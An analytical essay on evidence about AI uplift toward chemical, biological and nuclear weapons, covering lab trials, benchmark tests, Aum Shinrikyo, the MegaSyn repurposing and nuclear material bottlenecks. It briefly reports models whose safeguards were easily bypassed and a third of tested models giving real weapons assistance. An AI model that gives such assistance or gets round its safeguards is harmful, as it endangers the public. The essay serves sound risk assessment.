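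On one of the eight sets, a long virology design problem, novices with models scored lower than those without (53.4% against 58.2%), though the difference is not meaningful. Both groups had been given the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this changed the task from finding the right source to reading it. If so, some of the uplift on the other sets may come from finding information rather than understanding it. But part of the instructions was accidentally missing from this task, so the result is weak evidence.

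Almost 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Those models were from 2025, however, and Anthropic has since added stricter biological filters to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

Models have also helped people plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists an Anthropic trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved participants' results by a factor of 2.53 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70. In a 2026 Anthropic trial with 33 participants, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet. The graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

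### Novices in the laboratory

None of these tests included laboratory work. Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight people in 2025 and found no evidence of uplift, while a pilot trial with ten people slightly favoured AI. Both trials were far too small to show whether AI provides uplift in the laboratory.

The research group Active Site ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody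 taught them the techniques or gave them a written procedure, and the people who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus not known to cause disease. Together they imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers had expected AI to double the success rate, as had a panel of subject experts and *superforecasters* (people with unusually good records of prediction).

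| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Panel's forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Four people in the AI group succeeded and five in the other group did, so two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

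The AI group made more partial progress, leading at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In that group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance, but was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little, and probably did not triple their chances.

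The result reassured many people who had expected worse. METR, one of whose researchers was a senior author of the trial, says several people somewhat lowered their estimates of current risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' views on biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result. They associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

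### Why novices gained so little

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the written and laboratory trials and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This difference has several possible explanations, with different implications for newer models.

One possible reason is that text cannot teach physical skills. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. If this is the main reason, better chatbots will not help much. But growing cells depends heavily on such skills, and more than half of the internet-only group managed it, many more than the organisers had expected. Participants struggled most with assembling DNA and producing the virus. At least for DNA assembly, decisions they made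 at a computer were an important part of the difficulty.

Another explanation is that the participants used the models badly. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' written tests, models working alone often scored higher than novices using models. However, participants in the laboratory trial who used the models more were no more likely to grow cells successfully, so telling people to use AI more would probably not be enough.

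The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks with a team from SecureBio and RAND. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set before assembling them. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, only 33 used the right pieces in their final attempt, only 29 of those also used a suitable method, and 12 people succeeded.

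This makes the hands-on barrier look smaller. Dividing the 12 successes by 56 gives a success rate of 21% for the physical work, but dividing by 29 gives 41%. If all 60 had started with a correct plan and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, it is good evidence that some failures that seemed to come from missing tacit knowledge came from bad advice, which a better model could correct.

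Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial could find greater uplift, but nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models during the experiment itself. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, but the results would still describe models that the companies had already replaced.

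Tests with newer models also suggest that AI still struggles with troubleshooting. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records available at the time of 20 real decisions in drug-discovery and genomics laboratories and asked them to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next step, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

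This makes the models' high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test less alarming. An expert who writes a clear question about a failed experiment has, in effect, given the model a hint. The LabBench agents had to find the important evidence themselves, as a novice's AI assistant would. On the other hand, choosing the next experiment in original research may be harder than repairing a procedure that has worked for others, so someone trying to copy a known pathogen might need less judgement than LabBench requires.

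Sceptics also object that a real attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials and combine separate tasks into one project, all while avoiding attention. In the trial, Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, and participants practised the tasks separately. The virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) thinks the wider debate relies too heavily on imagined scenarios. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, she calls them "speculative historical fiction about pathogens" and says that people usually turn to them when they lack evidence. Her objection has some force against claims that a novice could soon cause a pandemic, but less against the trials, which are attempts to replace scenarios with measurements.

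It may also be a mistake to focus on novices. A model may help people with laboratory training more, because they can spot bad advice. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 could speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. Nobody appears to have measured experts' uplift in a controlled laboratory trial, and METR warns that such trials will be much harder to run than trials with novices. In the formula above, help for novices raises N and help for experts raises p for a small number of groups, so the danger could come from either.

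### Automated and remote laboratories

If a lack of hands-on skill holds attackers back, machines might supply that skill. *Cloud laboratories* run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. *A Critical Moment for AIxBio Safety and Security*, Teran's summary of a forecasting exercise by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues that these and other automated systems are removing the need for years of hands-on training. Fully automated research may be possible within a decade.

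Current systems still need a lot of human help. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and operate the equipment. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA and read it back. The person making a request needs little expertise, but only because other people have already used theirs to build and configure the laboratory. People also prepared the chemicals, replaced supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. The experiments involved only DNA and related molecules, without living cells, so they left out much of the work that the Active Site participants had to do.

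OpenAI has begun to test how much of this work a model could do without people. In a simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, a project that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the model had to design the experiment, operate instruments and recover from mistakes with no further guidance. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility and could include only the problems its designers anticipated. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

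Automation could matter more when combined with biological design tools. These learn from biological data, such as DNA and protein sequences, and propose new molecules or organisms, whereas a chatbot works mainly in ordinary language and can explain or plan an experiment. Bettelheim and Owens report that a Stanford team used generative AI other than a chatbot to design a synthetic virus. Biological design tools have usually required specialist knowledge, but *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbot-based agents can begin to operate them. Having good ideas for what to design is a separate problem, and two pandemic experts who tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI concluded that it struggled to come up with creative or novel biological threats.

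An attacker would still need access to an automated laboratory. Building one takes money and engineers, which rules out most novices. Renting time in a cloud laboratory is easier, but its owner can check who the customers are and what they ask for, much as companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders. Teran worries that automation will remove the trained scientists who might now notice a suspicious experiment. If the owner doesn't check customers and their requests, a cloud laboratory could give a novice the hands-on skill that a chatbot can't, but good checks might make it riskier for an attacker than a private room.

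## The case for chemistry first

Small groups have already killed people with chemical weapons without help from AI. Proponents of ranking chemistry first argue from this record that a chemical attack requires the least new expertise. The classic agents are decades old. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) reports that chemists know how to make them and have published some of the methods. A chemical agent also isn't alive, so its makers don't need to find a dangerous strain, keep it growing or prevent contamination. If a group starts closer to a chemical weapon than to the other kinds, modest help from AI could be enough for a first attack.

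Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of the Aum Shinrikyo cult, drew the same contrast in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Biology requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", he said, but in chemistry, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe." If he is right, chemistry depends less than biology on tacit knowledge and more on written instructions, which language models are good at providing. But his claim assumes appropriate training, and a recipe that works for a trained chemist may not work for a novice.

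The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, asked a group of scientific advisers to study the question. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concludes that people could misuse AI tools to "lower the expertise and time required" to design or modify toxic chemicals, but it doesn't estimate by how much.

### Aum Shinrikyo

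Aum is the best test of the argument because the same group tried both chemical and biological weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that by 1995 the group had about 10,000 members in Japan and some two dozen properties, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Bleek, a non-proliferation scholar, worked on the early stages of Danzig's study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (CNAS, 2011). The researchers on that study interviewed senior members of the cult, some of them on death row.

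Aum Shinrikyo's chemical programme produced sarin, a nerve agent. On June 27, 1994, members released it in a residential part of Matsumoto where three judges hearing a lawsuit lived (Olson, *Aum Shinrikyo*, 1999). On March 20, 1995, they released it in the Tokyo subway. The Tokyo attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500 (Zanders, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). Global Security Newswire puts the combined death toll of the two attacks at 20.

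Aum's biological programme appears to have harmed nobody. The cult failed in ten attempts to spread anthrax bacteria or botulinum toxin, a poison that certain bacteria produce, according to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*. Danzig's team estimated that the cult made 450 metric tons of liquid while trying to produce the toxin, but mice exposed to the liquid showed no ill effects. A member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but did not become ill.

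Bleek thinks Aum's biological weapons programme most likely failed because the cult never had a dangerous strain of either organism. Its anthrax strain was one used in vaccines. But he thinks other problems would probably have stopped the cult even with the right strains. It struggled with contamination, and its methods of spreading the material were crude. The head of the programme had studied virology at doctoral level but lacked tacit knowledge of working with bacteria. By contrast, the equipment and materials for sarin were easy to buy.

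Comparing Aum's chemical and biological weapons is informative because the money, the leader and the intention to kill were the same for both. But it is only one case, and the biologist in charge was working outside his speciality. A cult with a good bacteriologist and a bad chemist might have done better with biological weapons than with chemical ones. Aum was also careless in ways that another group might not be.

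The case's implications for AI are less clear. Aum already knew enough to make sarin by 1994, so a chatbot could not have sped up that weapon by much. Better advice might have helped more with biology, where the cult lacked the right organisms, but it would still have faced the later obstacles. The ease of chemistry therefore makes an early attack more likely but limits how much of it could be attributed to AI. AI would make the most difference to groups with less expertise than Aum. Even then, an attack on the scale of Tokyo would be hard to call "net new" in OpenAI's sense, because Aum carried one out long before 2021.

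### Obstacles to a chemical attack

A would-be attacker today would probably find it harder to buy materials than Aum did. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, two years after the Tokyo attack, lists toxic chemicals and the *precursors* used to make them. It also has a system for checking that countries comply, which the treaty on biological weapons lacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some experts still see regulated materials, equipment and complex procedures as serious obstacles for novices. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of AI in chemistry, emphasises control of the supply chain as knowledge becomes easier to get.

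The controls have gaps. Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine, which is widely available because it is used to treat water. The OPCW's advisers also worry about automated laboratories, where a customer could in principle order the synthesis of a complex molecule without buying its ingredients or touching the equipment. Authorities that watch for suspicious purchases might see only part of the activity. But the advisers say these systems are still most common in advanced research settings.

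Another obstacle is that a nerve agent can kill the person making it. A beginner following a chatbot's advice would be in particular danger, because they might not notice if the advice was wrong. This should deter some attackers and stop others, but it isn't a reason to expect biology to come first, because biological agents can also harm the people making them. Bleek thinks Aum's members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to their biological agents if those agents had worked.

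A group that makes a chemical agent still has to produce enough of it and spread it effectively. Peter Bergen, a terrorism researcher writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), is unimpressed by terrorists' record with chemical weapons. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the CIA officer who led operations against the bombers later recalled that the deaths came from the explosions rather than the chlorine. The Islamic State made mustard gas between 2015 and 2017, but only at low concentrations, even though it had some 30,000 fighters and could tax a population larger than New York City's. Bergen also notes that a gunman in Orlando killed 49 people in 2016, more than twice as many as Aum's two sarin attacks combined. Even if AI made chemical weapons easier to produce, many terrorists might still prefer guns.

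Because a chemical agent isn't contagious, the number of victims also depends on how much of it the attackers release, as *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, an essay by a chemist who works on AI, points out. Suppose an attacker infects ten people with a disease, and each case causes two more. The number of new cases in generation g is

N(g) = 10 × 2^g

After ten generations there are about 10,000 new cases, with no further action by the attacker. If a chemical were equally effective each time, an attacker would need to release 1,000 times as much to go from ten victims to 10,000. In practice, an outbreak may die out or meet a strong public health response, and a chemical release in a crowded place can injure thousands, as in Tokyo. But a chemical attacker has to produce and deliver all of the chemical that causes the harm.

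The argument that chemical harm will arrive first therefore rests on small attacks. The Tokyo subway sarin attack would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm only if thousands of the injuries were grave, though it could more easily meet California's lower standard.

### Why developers combine chemistry with biology

OpenAI relies on biological tests because of "the higher potential severity of biological threats relative to chemical ones", according to a footnote in its 2025 framework. The company still plans safeguards against both.

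Prioritizing biological risks is a reasonable way to save lives with a limited testing budget. Suppose that AI doubles an attacker's chance of success in both domains, from 10% to 20% for chemical attacks and from 0.1% to 0.2% for biological ones. If 100 groups try each kind of attack, AI adds an average of ten successful chemical attacks and 0.1 successful biological ones. If each chemical attack kills 13 people, as in Tokyo, and each biological attack kills a million, AI adds 130 expected deaths from chemistry and 100,000 from biology. These numbers are invented, but a similar conclusion follows whenever the two kinds of attack differ by a larger factor in severity than in likelihood.

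The same numbers suggest that chemistry will be the first domain in which AI helps someone carry out a successful attack. A company that wants to prevent the most deaths should therefore test different things from a forecaster who wants to predict the first attack.

The combination is also practical, because chemists and biologists share many laboratory methods, toxins belong partly to both fields, and tests of whether a model can find information or diagnose a failed experiment can use much of the same software. But a biological score is not a reliable measure of chemical ability. A model might know a great deal about making chemicals but little about growing viruses, and it could then cross the chemical part of OpenAI's High threshold without any separate test to show it. If chemistry takes less expertise, we would expect a model to acquire the chemical ability first.

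Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that the risk of a pandemic virus is a poor proxy for other threats. They want separate tests because making and using sarin involves entirely different technical steps from making and using a virus. They also think that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. Aum's history only partly supports this idea. The cult did move between the two kinds of weapon, but it turned to chemical weapons as a substitute after its biological ones failed.

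These critics could give more weight to the fact that the joint category extends safeguards to chemistry. When OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025, the rating called for safeguards against chemical misuse as well, even without a chemical test. The lack of a test was therefore most dangerous before that date, when a model could have been good enough at chemistry to need the safeguards without triggering them. It may still matter for the quality of those safeguards. AISI reports that a model's protections are often much easier to get round on topics other than biological misuse, though it doesn't give a separate result for chemistry.

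### Tests of chemical ability

Some evaluators test chemistry separately. AISI has one set of more than 280 open-ended questions for chemistry and another for biology, covering subjects such as laboratory techniques and experiment design. It compares models with people who have doctorates or similar experience. Among models released up to October 2025, the best scored about 60% above the experts on biology, and AISI described chemistry as "quickly catching up".

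Part of the difference may arise because the experts scored higher on the chemistry questions (48%) than on the biology questions (38%). To beat the experts by 60%, a model needs a score of about 61% in biology but about 77% in chemistry. The smaller lead in chemistry therefore doesn't mean that models know less chemistry than biology. The results are also more than a year old, and leading models have improved a great deal since.

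AISI also tested whether models could help people troubleshoot experiments. Human experts scored 38% on the chemistry questions and 44% on the biology ones, and every leading model AISI tested in 2025 outperformed them. Such help matters in chemistry because a failed reaction can confuse a beginner as much as a failed cell culture. But there is less evidence about whether the advice helps people in practice. In a biological study, AISI found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus as non-experts with only the internet. AISI gives no equivalent figure for chemistry, and Active Site's laboratory trial involved only biology.

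Companies often use a simpler test, WMDP-Chem, which is the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has 408 multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to chemical weapons and explosives. Amazon includes it in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), alongside 1,273 questions from the biology part. But the company has only one threshold for all CBRN weapons, and a model crosses it by letting a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon, which a multiple-choice test can't show.

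The *Beam Model Technical Report* assesses chemical weapons under their own heading, using WMDP-Chem, and warns that a higher score doesn't by itself demonstrate the ability to develop or use a weapon. Shanghai AI Laboratory uses a wider range of tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), including predicting how toxic a molecule is. Another test measures whether a model recognises and refuses dangerous requests. A model that refuses may still have the knowledge, so the result is evidence about access more than capability.

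*It's time we took chem out of chem bio* argues that even a test on 500 dangerous chemicals would miss much of the risk. A model that can identify a compound as poisonous may be unable to plan its production, work out why a reaction failed or adapt a process to larger quantities. The essay proposes testing those abilities directly, using images and instrument readings as well as text. Such tests would reflect the obstacles that mattered to Aum and the Islamic State better than a quiz does, but they would be expensive and dangerous to publish in detail.

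The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction, according to CTC Sentinel. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third of the models gave "real assistance" with making such a weapon or planning an attack. These results cover several kinds of weapon, so we can't tell from them whether chemistry is ahead, but they suggest that a would-be attacker could find a model that would answer.

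### The 40,000 molecules

The best-known demonstration of AI's chemical danger came from a drug-discovery program, before ChatGPT existed. The Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute that works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, helps run a conference on the security implications of new science. For the 2021 conference, a team at the US company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals considered how someone might misuse its software, MegaSyn. The program normally proposes molecules that might make good drugs and avoids those it predicts will be toxic, but the team changed it to seek toxic ones.

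An AI drug discovery program proposed 40,000 substances in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which the program predicted would be more toxic than VX. The researchers published their findings in 2022 as a warning and withheld operational details.

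If proposing a dangerous molecule counts as a dangerous capability, chemistry arrived about four years before OpenAI's first High rating for biology. But nobody made or tested the new molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily people can redirect such software, but not that the molecules were as toxic as predicted. Even if they were, an attacker might not be able to make them, keep them stable or spread them. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, quoted in CTC Sentinel, compares the list of molecules with the lists drug companies produce, which start with millions of compounds and yield few worth manufacturing.

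The experiment is also weak evidence that a small group will attack soon. Brackmann and colleagues argue that traditional agents are easier to make than new ones because the methods already exist. Terrorists who want to attack soon therefore have little reason to start with an untested molecule.

A government with a large laboratory might have more use for a new toxic chemical. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on the treaty's lists, but inspectors could find a new one harder to recognise. The OPCW's advisers say that thousands of chemical relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal and fall outside current controls. They propose that the organisation use AI to look for these substances so that it can prepare for them before anyone tries to make them.

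## Why nuclear is usually ranked last

Nuclear weapons usually come last in these rankings because building one requires fissile material, which a language model can't supply. An attacker's main bottleneck is getting this material rather than learning what to do with it, according to *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a summary of expert discussions published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The rankings concern people who want to build or steal a weapon. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) covers the separate debate over whether AI could lead governments to use the weapons they already have.

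### Uranium and plutonium

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain the explosive chain reaction a bomb needs. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which can't. The two forms behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in weight, a process called *enrichment*. The alternative is plutonium, which exists in nature only in traces. A country makes it by irradiating uranium in a reactor, then separating the plutonium from the highly radioactive waste in the used fuel, which is called *reprocessing*.

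The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. It plans its inspections around a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material from which it can't rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that a bomb can require less than these amounts, which people often mistake for the minimum. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it would struggle to afford.

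Producing even these small quantities takes large plants. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, so getting 25 kg would take about 3.6 tonnes of natural uranium if a plant could extract all of it, and real plants can't. For plutonium, a US government study in the 1960s estimated that making 50 kg, about six significant quantities, would take a 200-megawatt reactor and separate processing plants. These would cost $60 million to build, more than half a billion dollars in today's money. Running them would take several hundred people and 100 tons of uranium a year.

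Plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel are hard to hide. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) notes that they give off detectable emissions or need large, visible buildings, whereas a country could assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory. Inspectors and intelligence agencies therefore concentrate on fissile material. They have made serious mistakes, such as largely missing Iraq's secret programme until 1991, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

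Fissile material is therefore the slowest input for almost any group that isn't a government to obtain, and a model that supplies only knowledge doesn't help such a group build a weapon sooner. As Bergen recounts in CTC Sentinel, a Pakistani nuclear scientist met Osama bin Laden before the September 11 attacks and showed him a sketch of how to build a bomb. Bin Laden said he had the fissile material, but al-Qaeda had very likely bought radioactive waste, so a better sketch would not have helped him.

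### The Nth Country Experiment

The 1960s cost estimate comes from an experiment that tested how much of a barrier design knowledge was. The "Nth country" in the experiment's name was whichever country might get the bomb next. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two young physicists who were not weapons experts, to design a nuclear weapon using only public information. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

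The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the project, reports that the work took about three person-years. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers but could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody would reveal a secret through a facial expression. They had a final design by the end of 1966, even though they had chosen the harder of the two wartime approaches because it was more interesting. Dobson later recalled a senior colleague telling him that the bomb's explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

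The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the experiment was such a clear success. He points out that government censors removed the official verdict from the report. In what remains of its critique, the laboratory said that its own calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' numbers and that confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein suspects the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most, if it had worked at all. The physicists were also unusually able, and the laboratory's James Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it.

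The experiment is thus better evidence that talented people could make a lot of progress using a library than that they could build a reliable weapon. A terrorist might settle for an unreliable one, since a much smaller explosion in the right place could still kill a great many people. But even if a model could now do everything the three physicists did, it would save an Nth country about three person-years of work, while the plutonium plants alone would need several hundred people every year.

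### Testing classified knowledge

Today's models are hard to test for knowledge of nuclear weapons. A company can hire virologists to write biology questions, but a realistic test of nuclear weapon design would need experts with security clearances, and the answers would be secret. Under US law, even the design information that Dobson and his colleagues worked out for themselves was secret as soon as they created it. OpenAI accepts that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

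Developers therefore depend on governments to test their models for dangerous nuclear information. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff tried to get such information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret computing environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), and later tested its successor. In its account of the partnership, Anthropic does not say how much of this information the models had.

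Anthropic did publish the accuracy of a new safeguard in August 2025. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs it could share outside government, and Anthropic used the list to build a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. The partners tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

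The perfect score on harmless prompts is limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because only about 80 of the 300 prompts were harmless. The classifier missed 5.2% of harmful prompts, and those misses accounted for its entire 3.8% error rate, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (0.038 / 0.052). A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have a 9% chance of a perfect score on 80 of them. In real use, where nearly everyone asking about nuclear topics is a student or someone worried by the news, that 3% would mean about 30,000 false alarms per million conversations. Anthropic found that the classifier flagged innocent discussions of events in the Middle East, though a second check that reviewed flagged conversations together corrected this.

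The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging evidence about limiting access to weapons advice, but outsiders can't tell from the published results whether a leading model's advice would be poor or very good. The case for ranking nuclear last therefore has to rest on the difficulty of getting fissile material, and it would be much weaker if AI could help someone get that material.

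### Theft and insiders

Theft would be the quickest way round the constraint, because a thief doesn't need an enrichment plant or a reactor. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the world's stock of separated plutonium at about 540 tons in 2020, of which 316 tons were civilian. The civilian stock alone is nearly 40,000 significant quantities. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into finished bomb components takes seven to ten days, assuming the group already has its workshops and has built and tested everything else. The agency has no legal authority over how countries guard their stocks, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*.

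In 2025 nuclear security specialists and AI developers met to discuss how AI might help a thief. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports that their main worry was a model's ability to draw conclusions from huge amounts of public information. Nuclear sites publish more for regulators and local residents than most attackers could read, and a model might use this information to identify a weakly protected site. It might also write convincing messages to deceive or recruit employees. Some specialists questioned how much of this was new, since older software can also sift large amounts of data. Attacking the most dangerous sites would probably still require someone to get inside.

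The Frontier Model Forum funded these meetings and based its own paper on them, so the two publications reflect the same body of expert opinion. The closest thing to an experiment is the nuclear part of Amazon's uplift trial, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. In it, 135 people with little or no nuclear training played a smuggler with $75,000 who had to obtain nuclear material and get it across a border. They did not have to plan how to build a bomb. Plans written with an unreleased AI model were not materially better than plans written with a search engine, and the experts who graded the AI-assisted plans gave them about an 8% chance of success.

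The argument from material would no longer hold after a successful theft. Wier and Bunn (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, conclude that there would be little reason to be confident that a highly capable group with enough material couldn't make a working bomb. Design advice from a model could then matter a good deal. But the AI abilities most useful to a thief are hacking, deception and planning, and criminals could use all of them against easier targets such as banks and hospitals. AI would probably contribute to serious harm there before it helped anyone steal plutonium.

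### Help for a state programme

A government can build the plants needed to make fissile material, so a lack of knowledge may hold it back more than it holds back a terrorist group. Allison and Herzog think AI could help a country design enrichment equipment, model reactors and plan reprocessing. Combined with 3D printing, it might also help the country make parts that export controls stop it from buying. The country would then get fissile material sooner, a possibility that the simple argument for ranking nuclear last leaves out.

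How much time AI saves depends on how much of the project is research. Suppose a country needs three years to get its enrichment technology working, three to build the plant and two to produce enough uranium. If AI halves the research time, the country has its uranium after six and a half years instead of eight. To save much more, AI would also have to speed up construction or production.

Allison and Herzog are mainly concerned that AI could make a programme easier to hide. They built a model in which one index, P, measures the technology available for hiding a weapons programme and another, D, measures the technology for detecting one. P starts at 20 and D at 50. D rises in two steps to 59 over ten years, while P follows

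P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

where t is in years and g depends on how fast AI improves. The higher P climbs above D, the more likely a secret programme is to escape notice. In one version of the model, countries start such programmes at a constant rate. In the other, more of them try once hiding has a large lead. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt goes undetected within ten years.

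| AI progress | Initial doubling time of P | Constant rate of attempts | More attempts when hiding is easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | 36 months | 16% | 16% |
| Steady | 25 months | 23% | 30% |
| Explosive | 7 months | 33% | 76% |

The alarming 76% figure follows largely from the model's assumptions. P can eventually reach 120, about twice the highest value of D, so fast enough progress guarantees that hiding eventually overtakes detection. In the explosive scenario, this happens after about 13 months. If P were capped at 55, hiding would never gain more than a trivial lead. Nobody has measured either index, and Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast. An undetected attempt would also still have to produce a bomb.

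The historical evidence is mixed. Some scholars expect governments to struggle to adopt AI in nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier technologies. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because businesses everywhere already use it, so a government can find people who know how to work with it. But they also count roughly ten technologically advanced countries that know how to produce fissile material and have chosen not to build weapons. More knowledge would change little for those countries, though a better chance of hiding a programme might tempt some of them.

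By helping a state build nuclear weapons, AI could spread them further, which would be very serious. Such help is less likely to make nuclear the first hazard to arrive, because the state would need years to build and run its plants and might then keep the weapon as a deterrent without ever using it. The public evidence so far consists of plausible mechanisms and simulations, with no documented case of a language model speeding up a weapons programme.

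### Radiological devices

None of this protects against radiological devices, which need no fissile material and cause no nuclear explosion. An attacker could use radioactive sources from hospitals or factories. Such an attack could contaminate part of a city, frighten many people and cost a great deal to clean up, but the radiation would probably kill few people. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones and gives them priority in its research.

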